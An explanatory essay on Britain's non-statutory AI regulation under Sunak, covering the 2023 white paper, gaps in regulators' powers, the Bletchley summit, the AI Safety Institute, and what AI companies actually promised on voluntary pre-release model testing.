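# Britain's non-statutory AI regulation and its claim to lead on AI safety, 2023–2024

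## What Britain did between March 2023 and July 2024

Between March 2023 and July 2024, the British government under Conservative Prime Minister Rishi Sunak ran two AI policies side by side. The domestic policy, which dates from a white paper of 29 March 2023, asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI under powers they already had. The government brought no new law to Parliament for this purpose. Its international policy was to gather governments and companies to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI, and to found a public institute to test those systems with the consent of the companies that build them. This policy reached its height on 1 and 2 November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

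| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | Boris Johnson's government publishes its National AI Strategy |
| 18 July 2022 | Ministers propose non-statutory principles for AI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 29 March 2023 | Sunak's government publishes the AI white paper |
| 24 April 2023 | Ministers commit £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| 24 May 2023 | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
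| 7 June 2023 | Sunak announces the summit |
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak speaks at the Royal Society and announces the AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park; the institute launches |
| February 2024 | The government answers the white paper consultation |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Britain and South Korea host the Seoul summit |
| 4 July 2024 | The Conservatives lose the general election |

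### White papers, Acts, regulators and frontier models

The UK Parliament's *White Papers* defines a white paper as a policy document setting out government proposals for future legislation, so that interested groups can comment before a bill reaches Parliament. The AI white paper fits that definition loosely, since its main proposal was not to introduce a bill for the time being.

A bill becomes an Act once the House of Commons and the House of Lords have approved it and the monarch has given Royal Assent, according to the UK Parliament's *What is an act of Parliament?*. An Act can require a company to hand over information or allow an official to ban a product, and a court will enforce it. Companies have no legal obligation to follow a principle that a minister publishes in a white paper.

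A regulator is a public body that supervises an industry or a kind of conduct, usually with powers from an Act. Ofcom covers broadcasting and online content, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data. Regulators' powers are uneven. The Information Commissioner can fine an organisation that breaks data protection law, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission cannot fine one that breaks equality law, according to a footnote in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). No British regulator was responsible for AI as such, and the government ruled out creating one in the white paper.

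"Frontier AI" refers mainly to the most capable foundation models at a given time. A foundation model is an AI system that its developer trains on a very large body of text, images or other data, and that people can then use for many different tasks. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the attending governments agreed, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems whose abilities could cause harm. Because the definition compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, a model that counted as frontier in November 2023 may be quite ordinary two years later.

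### The line Sunak inherited

Sunak inherited the domestic policy from Johnson's government. In September 2021 Johnson's ministers published a ten-year plan, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021). In its foreword they promised to build the "most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world", and they planned a white paper on AI regulation for early 2022. In about a page on long-term safety near the end, the government wrote that it took seriously the risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities whose aims diverge from those of its makers. The worry that Sunak took up in 2023 was therefore already part of official policy, though the steps attached to it were mostly to assess risks and coordinate departments.

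In July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published a preliminary paper in place of the white paper expected early that year. In the foreword, the Secretary of State, Nadine Dorries, called for a framework that was "proportionate, light-touch and forward-looking". The paper already contained most of the later policy. Officials proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to issue principles without statutory backing "in the first instance". They wanted regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical ones. They also rejected the European Union's method, which started from a fixed legal definition of AI, and presented a nimbler regime as something Brexit had made possible.

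In November 2022, about five weeks after Sunak became Prime Minister, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent answers to almost any request. DIGIT, a technology news outlet, credited it with setting off the surge of interest in AI and intensifying the debate over regulation. In February 2023, Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology under Michelle Donelan, who became responsible for the white paper.

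Donelan published the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, a little over a year late by the 2021 timetable. It sets out five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. She wrote that the government did not "initially" intend to legislate, though ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles later if experience showed a need for one. More than 400 individuals and organisations commented, and the government did not respond until February 2024.

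### From a taskforce for adoption to a summit on safety

On 24 April 2023, less than four weeks after the white paper, Sunak and Donelan announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in a government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They modelled it on the body that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Its brief included safety from the start, but also building "sovereign" national capabilities, making purchases for public services and spreading the technology through the economy. Ministers expected the first pilots in public services within six months. From this announcement alone, the taskforce looked like an industrial policy with a safety component.

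The emphasis changed quickly. In the foreword to the March white paper, Donelan had listed physical harm, damage to national security and harm to mental health as risks. Eight weeks later, on 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the three companies the government regarded as the most advanced developers. According to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed voluntary measures the companies were considering and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Within days, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

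On 7 June, as Sunak visited Washington to see President Biden, his office announced that Britain would hold the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government made the case for Britain as host in its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, citing the country's third place in the world for AI behind the United States and China, the London offices of the leading laboratories, and the freedom to move faster outside the EU.

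On 18 June the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018, agreed to measures against conflicts of interest that included selling personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. The appointment notice, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research a key focus for the months before the summit and recorded a promise from AI companies to give the taskforce early or priority access to their models.

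By September the new direction had a new name. Ministers told Parliament on 19 September, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), that they had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its part in judging risks to public safety and global security. Its advisory board now included:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing;
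- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency;
- Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI alignment;
- Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, as vice-chair.

In the same update, ministers postponed their response to the white paper consultation until after the Bletchley summit so that they could take its outcome into account.

Sunak set out the government's position in a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) contains most of the plans for the following week. He published the government's analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and defended the invitation to China. He proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and announced that Britain would establish an AI Safety Institute, which he called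 the first in the world.

### Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023

About 150 people attended the AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed participants as 27 foreign governments, 46 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry organisations, and seven multilateral bodies, including the United Nations and the European Commission. The companies included OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French start-up Mistral. Chinese participants on the list included the government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent. The list also included critics of AI companies, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute.

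On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Its main diplomatic achievement was to include both the United States and China. (New Zealand, which had been expected to join, did so only in October 2024.) The declaration recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and said that companies developing frontier AI bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The governments also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to governance, which is the language of Britain's own white paper.

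The Declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, and no company was a party to it. In it, governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. It does not require any government to pass a law, test a model, stop a release or report to anyone. It contains no penalties, and the only date it mentions is 2024, when the governments hoped to meet again. They also accepted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances.

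A smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or laboratories met on the second day, without China. They agreed, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), that governments and developers would work together to test new models before and after release. All the countries at the summit also backed a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair. In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) listed four results: the testing agreement, the report, the Declaration and the promise of further summits in South Korea and France.

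The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists "more ambitious policies" for later meetings. Multiple participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. The summary also records a suggestion that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, so that the model would have to pass checks before release.

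The AI Safety Institute (AISI) opened the same day. It was the Frontier AI Taskforce, renamed and made permanent, with Hogarth still as chair and the same advisory board. The UK government's launch notice, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave its mission as preventing surprise to Britain and humanity from sudden advances in AI, and its first task as building the means to test the models that companies expected to release in 2024. AISI had partnerships with a similar new American institute and the government of Singapore, and priority access to a new public supercomputer. The institute was, and remains, a testing and research body, not a regulator, and it had no power to demand access to a model or block its release. A later government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

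### After the summit

A week later, ministers told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They added that a robust domestic regulatory framework had to underpin international agreements, and that they would respond to the white paper consultation by the end of the year. The government published its response in February 2024, keeping the non-statutory framework and describing the conditions under which it would legislate.

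South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, a smaller meeting that the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* presented as building on Bletchley. Sunak called a general election on the summit's second day. The Conservatives lost it to Keir Starmer's Labour Party on 4 July, and Sunak left office the next day. His government had not put a bill to control frontier models before Parliament in the fifteen months since the white paper.

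In his Royal Society speech, Sunak said that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the researchers' warning about extinction, though he added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them to mark their own homework. A few sentences later he said, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." Before the summit opened, Matthew Gill and Paul Shepley of the Institute for Government, a think tank, contrasted Britain's activity abroad with its "light touch domestic approach" (Gill and Shepley, 2023, in *Government*). The speech had already raised a question that runs through this period. Why would a government that believed loss of control over AI was possible, and that companies should not be the only judges of their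 own models, decline to legislate and leave each company free to refuse testing?

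## What the non-statutory framework covered and what it left out

Existing laws applied to AI even though the government declined to write new ones for it. A British bank that charged a woman more for a loan because of her race would have broken the Equality Act 2010, whether a clerk or an algorithm set the price. Anyone who fed personal data into an AI system had to obey data protection law, and companies selling medical devices had to meet safety requirements even if the devices contained AI. In March 2023 ministers supplemented these laws with a set of non-statutory principles.

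Only the principles are non-statutory. Ministers asked regulators to pursue them as aims, using the powers they already have under Acts of Parliament. A regulator can punish a company that ignores the principles only if the company has also broken an existing law.

The non-statutory framework is more than self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules, because a public body decides what the principles mean in its field. It also differs from a voluntary commitment, such as a company's promise to let AISI test a model, which the company can go back on without breaking any law. People often call the British approach "sectoral", which is a little misleading because some existing regulators, such as the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), already work across the whole economy. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, a research body for data science and AI, told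 a UK Parliament committee in October 2023 that he read the white paper as a choice between existing regulators and a new one.

In its white paper, the UK government wrote that it did not plan to extend any regulator's remit, and that people would gain no new rights or routes to redress at this stage. Some regulators had already told officials that they had no statutory basis even to consider the principles.

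### How the mechanism worked

Officials described AI by two characteristics instead of defining it in law, because they thought a legal definition would soon go out of date. They called it adaptive, because it infers patterns from data in ways its makers may not foresee, and autonomous, because it can make decisions without a person's continuous control.

The framework also kept the 2022 paper's rule of regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for a clothing shop poses very different risks from a similar one that helps to diagnose patients, and officials saw no sense in applying the same rules to both. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this position to 2018, when the British debate was mostly about bias and discrimination. The rule suits such harms, since a biased lending system does its damage when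 a lender uses it.

The five principles were:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** A system should work reliably and resist attack throughout its life, and the people responsible should keep reassessing its risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how it reaches its decisions, to a degree that fits the risk.
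- **Fairness.** A system should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** It should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from development to use.
- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a harmful decision "where appropriate".

On paper, these principles covered a system's whole life cycle, including its development, but the regulators' powers mostly did not. Much of the later criticism stems from this mismatch.

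Ministers expected each regulator to work out which principles mattered in its field and to publish guidance on how they fitted with existing law. Where a business answered to several regulators, those regulators were to write the guidance together. The white paper's fictional example is Good AI Recruitment Limited, which uses AI to shortlist job applicants. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the inspectorate for employment agencies might jointly advise it on what to tell applicants and how to check for bias. Such guidance helps firms that want to comply understand their legal duties, but it cannot add to those duties.

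To coordinate the system, the government planned several "central functions" inside its own departments. Officials would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, monitor whether the framework worked, scan for new developments, and help innovators through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which regulators advise firms on new products. The risk team would also cover "high impact but low probability" risks, among which the government listed existential risks from artificial general intelligence. The extreme risks that Sunak took up later in 2023 were therefore already part of his domestic policy in March, as something to monitor. If the team found a risk that no regulator covered, it could propose a remedy, such as a change to a regulator's remit.

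Ministers held in reserve a duty on regulators, not companies, to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken account of each principle, but could then have decided that its field needed no action. Even this mild duty was to wait until a trial period had ended and parliamentary time allowed.

*Regulating AI in the UK*, a July 2023 briefing from the independent Ada Lovelace Institute, objects that a regulator could satisfy a duty merely to have regard to the principles by telling ministers that it had considered them when it set its strategy. The institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against fixed indicators. In *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* (2023), the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells thought that regulators should have a much stronger duty to ensure that everyone in their field complied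 with every principle.

Most consultation respondents supported the duty, though nearly a quarter said regulators would need more resources to carry it out. About a third wanted further legal measures, and many of them suggested wider powers for regulators. In its February 2024 response, the UK government said it still expected to introduce the duty after a trial period, but that for the moment the non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability". It left office without doing so. The duty would not have addressed frontier developers as such, because it would only have required regulators to keep the principles in mind when using their existing powers. It would not have given any regulator power over a model that nobody in its field had yet bought.

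### Why the government called action on foundation models premature

Officials saw this difficulty in the March 2023 white paper. In a case study on large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they wrote that these models were unlikely to fall squarely within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product that other companies had built on it. They still concluded that "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action", because doing so would risk stifling innovation, preventing people from adopting AI and distorting a thriving British industry.

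The white paper gives other reasons. Researchers disagreed about how foundation models worked, what risks they posed and even what they could do. Officials feared that making developers legally responsible for everything other firms did with their models would hamper innovation, and they thought it too soon to decide who should be liable for what.

Uncertainty of this kind is a fair reason to delay detailed safety rules but a much weaker reason to delay a duty to report, since reports would have given the government some of the information it lacked. Officials raised the option of such a duty in the same case study, suggesting that the government might monitor the computing power companies used to train their models and that this "could involve statutory reporting requirements for models over a certain size". The consultation included a question about measuring computing power, but Sunak's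 government never brought forward the requirement. After the Bletchley summit, it made a fuller argument for testing models before legislating.

### One model, three uses

To see where the powers lay, suppose an American company trains a foundation model and releases it in 2023. A British bank uses it to score loan applicants, an employer uses it to shortlist candidates, and a hospital uses it to decide which patients need attention first.

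| Step | Who in Britain could act | Under what law |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | The ICO, if the company used personal data and British law applied to it | UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Data Protection Act 2018 |
| The company releases the model | No regulator with power to test the model or delay its release | None |
| The bank scores applicants | The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the ICO and the EHRC | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, data protection law, Equality Act 2010 |
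| The employer shortlists candidates | The EHRC, the ICO, and a tribunal if a candidate sues | Equality Act 2010, data protection law |
| The hospital ranks patients | The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and the ICO | Medical devices law, data protection law |

The framework appears strongest in the bank's case. The FCA supervises banks' dealings with their customers and has detailed rules on fair treatment. The ICO could ask whether the bank had processed applicants' data fairly and respected the limits on fully automated decisions. If the model offered worse terms to women or black applicants, the Equality Act would also apply.

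The employer has no such supervisor, because no British regulator is responsible for hiring as a whole. The EHRC could look into a case, though it cannot issue fines. More probably, enforcement would depend on a rejected candidate who suspected discrimination and was willing to bring a claim. The government's 2024 response gave a similar example. An invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, Ms Smith, who files a discrimination claim. The supplier had built the tool on a foreign company's foundation model, which had learned from biased employment records. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm liable and, in limited circumstances, the supplier. Officials acknowledged that equality law can hardly reach anyone except the organisation that uses the tool, even when somebody else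 is better placed to fix the fault.

The MHRA could apply medical devices law to the hospital's triage tool, and it had been working on guidance for AI in such devices since before the white paper. The ICO would cover the patients' records. The white paper noted that it was unclear who would be liable if a triage system gave wrong advice, and that this could make it harder for an injured patient to get redress.

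If the same bias in the American model caused trouble in all three places, the FCA, the EHRC and the MHRA might each discover it separately and deal only with the organisation involved, and the model would go on producing the same errors for every other customer. The CMA did review the market for foundation models in 2023, and the government pointed out that some regulators could enforce existing laws against developers. But it also admitted that many could struggle to do so, and that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems had "the least coverage by existing regulation" while their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks.

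Bias comes to light when people use a model, but a dangerous ability may not. The banks, employers and hospitals using the model would have no reason to find out whether it could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and neither would their regulators. The ICO could investigate personal data in the training set, but data protection law gave it no grounds to ask whether the model could design a toxin. Nobody in Britain could order the company to test for such abilities, share its results or withhold the model. The government set up AISI in November 2023 to look for these dangers, but AISI could only ask companies to cooperate.

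### Gaps in coverage and capacity

Soon after the white paper, Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman on science and technology in the House of Lords, wrote in a PoliticsHome article, *The long-awaited AI Governance White Paper falls far short*, that regulators would have "no new enforcement powers". He called the policy "toothless exhortation", a phrase he repeated in the Lords on 24 July 2023. In that debate he also criticised "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). He said that existing law covered some problems, such as bias under the Equality Act, but that nothing obliged a company to design its systems to be transparent or explainable, and that liability for how they performed was very unclear.

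The FCA has sufficient enforcement powers over lending, so it is unfair to call the arrangements there "toothless". The word is accurate for the principles themselves, which carry no penalties, and for the arrangements for developing models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found that coverage was patchy even for the uses of AI, where the government's approach was meant to be strong. Recruitment and employment had no comprehensive oversight, and an uneven network of regulators oversaw education and policing. Government departments that used AI to administer benefits or detect tax fraud often had no direct regulator, and neither did much of the private sector, including retail. According to Computer Weekly's *'Significant gaps' in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, the institute's longer report described "large swathes" of the economy as unregulated or only partly regulated. Ministers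 had set out five principles for every sector without explaining who would apply them where regulation was missing or partial. A legal analysis commissioned by the institute concluded that people affected by AI-informed decisions lacked sufficient protection and often could not get redress.

Meanwhile, the government was proposing to loosen one of the laws its framework relied on. On the day of the white paper, Donelan (2023) told the Commons in *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* that a data bill would recast a general prohibition on solely automated decisions as a right to specific safeguards. Ministers presented this as a clarification that would help businesses. Under the bill, the bank in the example above could more easily have let the model decide alone on the loan applicant, though she could still have asked for a human to intervene. The institute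 called the bill's changes to data protection "a serious misstep". The bill had not become law when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

The government largely agreed with its critics that many regulators also lacked capacity. Its own research had found gaps at many of them in technical expertise, in knowledge of how companies were using AI, and in the ability to work with other regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that regulating each safety-critical industry, such as civil nuclear power, aviation, medicines or rail, costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and it expected AI to need similar funding. It also observed that many regulators were equipped to examine a technology only when somebody used or sold it, which left them badly placed to deal with a foundation model.

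Sanchez-Graells worried that vague principles might weaken existing law. Under the fairness principle AI systems "should not" undermine legal rights, whereas under the law they must not, and he feared that regulators and companies would come to treat binding duties as matters of good practice. This seems the less serious of his complaints, since the government told regulators to apply the principles in accordance with existing law, and a policy paper cannot repeal an Act. His criticism of the gaps was stronger. Ministers acknowledged that some risks fell between regulators, but one passage left regulators to identify solutions with the government, while another gave the job to the central risk team. He asked who was responsible for finding these risks, and why the government had not already closed the gaps it knew about. He was most concerned about the public sector, where the state would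 be using AI on citizens without committing to any new safeguards.

### The government's reply

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, answered Clement-Jones and other peers in the same debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He pointed to the regulators' expertise in their own sectors, which the central functions would support. He called the white paper a first step and said the government was "unafraid to take further steps if needed". According to the fuller argument in the white paper, existing regulators are best placed to analyse risks in detail and enforce the rules in their fields, and a new AI regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with their work.

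There are good reasons to rely on existing regulators. The MHRA already knows what a safe triage tool looks like, which a general AI regulator would have had to learn. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment of the white paper, accepts that a sector-led approach could produce new forms of oversight that suit their context. The Labour minister Lord Vallance took the same view after the change of government, saying of existing regulators in July 2025, "They are the experts" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But he was talking about most AI systems, and knowledge of a sector is little help with a model that belongs to no sector. Camrose's reply did not address that half of Clement-Jones's complaint.

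On 6 February 2024, more than ten months after the white paper, the government published initial guidance on how regulators should interpret the white paper's principles and announced £10 million to build up their skills and tools. It asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI and an account of their current capabilities by 30 April. It also promised a steering committee to coordinate regulators and a review of gaps in their powers. The department had also been hiring, and its AI staff grew from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of the year, including the staff of AISI.

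The £10 million was small by most comparisons. In April 2023 the government had committed ten times as much to a single body, the Foundation Model Taskforce. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the increase but said it fell well short of the hundreds of millions a year that Britain spends on safety in other critical industries. Ministers intended the £10 million for research and practical tools, while the institute had asked for funds to expand monitoring and enforcement.

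It is also hard to tell how much the principles changed what regulators did. The government cited the ICO and the MHRA as examples of progress, but it described both as continuing with existing plans that happened to fit the principles. The review of powers was less advanced. Sunak's successors had left the law mostly unchanged by September 2026, when the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. According to the report, the legal landscape was still "patchy and confused", no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, and AI developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that used their systems.

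## What companies promised on voluntary testing and what they delivered

Since no British regulator could order a developer to hand over a model, AISI could test only what the companies let it test. Ministers, companies and journalists all called this "access", but the word covers arrangements that differ a great deal. A company can give AISI any of the following:

- Notice: the company tells AISI that a new model is coming, and roughly when.
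- Testing after release: AISI examines a model that the public can already use. This asks little of the company, because AISI can put questions to the model much as a paying customer does.
- Testing before release: AISI examines the model while the company can still change it or hold it back.
- Time and depth: AISI gets long enough to do the work and sees more than a customer would, such as a version without its safety filters or details of the training data.
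- Publication: the company accepts that AISI will tell the public what it found.
- Delay: the company agrees to wait for AISI's results, or to withhold the model if they are bad.

A company could truthfully say it had allowed pre-deployment testing even if it showed AISI the model only three days before launch, insisted on secrecy and ignored the results.

Three days would allow time for little more than running automated tests. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives a rough timetable. Automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks including checking and writing up the results. A standard round, in which researchers probe the model by hand and devise new ways around its safeguards, takes another week or two. The deepest tests take several weeks. They include red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model,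 and sometimes trials that compare how well people do a task with and without it. AISI moves on to slower tests only if the quicker ones turn up something surprising or worrying. A company that allows one week therefore limits AISI to the automated tests or little more, even if those tests find something worrying.

### "Early or priority access"

The first public promise came on 12 June 2023, before the government had appointed a chair for its taskforce. In his London Tech Week speech, Sunak (2023) announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said this would help Britain build better evaluations and understand the systems' opportunities and risks.

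The companies promised "early or priority access". Early access would normally mean access before the public has it. Priority access could mean just a larger or faster allowance on a model already on sale, and a company that gave only this would have kept its word. Sunak did not say how early access would be, how many models it would cover, or whether the taskforce could publish anything. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what type of data the companies had pledged to share. At minimum, the June promise covered testing after release on favourable terms. It may also have covered testing before release, but it did not cover publishing results or delaying a release.

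### What the Bletchley statement contains

Most summaries of the second day at Bletchley describe a firmer commitment than the chair's statement that the UK government published. Britain, as host, recorded the session's conclusions, and the companies did not issue a pledge of their own. The industry participants were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. They and the governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks.

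The participants also acknowledged the need to assess new models rigorously before and after deployment. They made developers responsible for devising and conducting safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluated the models, but only those "developed within their countries" and under local law. Most of the companies were American, so, read literally, this left the United States to ensure outside testing of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Britain had the best claim to do so for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The participants also preserved governments' right to protect their citizens from models built elsewhere, but did not specify how they would do this.

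No company committed in this text to notifying AISI of a model, handing one over, or waiting for a test result. Governments planned to share test results with one another where they could do so safely, a narrower step than publishing them.

Sunak described the session in stronger terms the same day, calling it a "landmark agreement" and saying that governments and companies would jointly test new models for safety before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The chair's statement does not mention access. The UK government's accompanying press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, says the companies agreed a plan, but its main text says only that both sides "recognised" their roles. In the same release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary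 commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

The companies' statements were vaguer than Sunak's. In the UK government's launch notice for AISI, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection and Amazon Web Services praised the new institute, as did senior executives of Microsoft and Meta. Several said they looked forward to working with it, but none mentioned giving it an unreleased model. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, offered to help develop "effective and workable benchmarks".

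Over the next six months, accounts differed on who had promised what. In February, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that nine leading companies, presumably counting Google and Google DeepMind as one, had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. Four days later, UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) returned to the careful wording that the companies had recognised the importance of collaborating. In May, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that firms had agreed at Bletchley to open up their models for pre-deployment testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) placed the promise before the summit and attributed it to Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Accounts thus put the number of companies that had committed themselves at three, four, nine or ten.

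### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made further promises in writing at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out how each company would measure the risks of its most advanced models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. In the most extreme cases, according to the UK government's announcement, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk below that level.

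This promise came closest to committing companies to delay. But each company sets its own threshold, does the measuring and decides whether it has crossed that threshold. Companies were to take advice on thresholds from trusted parties, including "home governments as appropriate", but for most of them that again did not mean the British government. They also promised to report publicly on what their models could do and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. They could keep that promise without letting AISI test anything, as long as they disclosed that it had not taken part.

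| | London Tech Week, June 2023 | Bletchley chair's statement, November 2023 | Sunak's account of Bletchley | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to AISI | No | No | No | No |
| Testing after release | Yes, at least as "priority" access | Endorsed in principle | Yes | No promise of access |
| Testing before release | Possibly, as "early" access | Endorsed in principle | Yes | No promise of access |
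| Time and depth | No | No | "Deepen" existing access, without details | No |
| Publication | No | Governments may share results with each other | No | Companies report on their models and say whether outsiders tested them |
| Delay | No | No | No | Yes, if the company judges that a risk exceeds its own threshold |

### The dispute of April 2024

A month before Seoul, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only main developer to have given AISI a model before release. The Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, summarised the story in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all failed to share their models before deployment. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it.

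Anthropic had already released its model in March. OpenAI and Meta were about to release theirs, so AISI still had a little time to test them first. Politico, citing four people close to the matter, reported that neither company had given AISI access.

The companies gave several explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with AISI on how to do it. A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Clegg said that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. People at other laboratories worried about leaked trade secrets and slower releases.

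Clark's explanation is the easiest to believe. AISI was five months old and had admitted in February that it could not evaluate every model that companies released. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had pressed AISI that month to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. AISI could solve these practical problems by hiring people and writing procedures. Trade secrets may also be a practical problem, since companies routinely protect them by contract.

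Meta's objection was different, because better procedures at AISI would not have resolved it. Britain and the United States had agreed on 2 April to test models jointly and share access to them, so a company could have satisfied both institutes in one exercise. But the chair's statement at Bletchley partly supported Meta, since the governments there had claimed a role in testing models built in their own countries.

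Readers of the newsletter questioned whether the companies had broken a promise. One could find no good source for a commitment to AISI and suspected that journalists had passed along a misunderstanding, though this reader had not heard anyone at the laboratories deny a commitment either. The newsletter's writer replied that the companies had probably made some verbal or handshake agreement and had violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating a specific written commitment. The writer's main evidence was Sunak's speech, the press release, and the fact that the companies did not dispute the agreement when Politico asked them about it. In another comment, a reader suggested that the chair's statement was the whole agreement, and the writer conceded that the companies had not broken it in that case.

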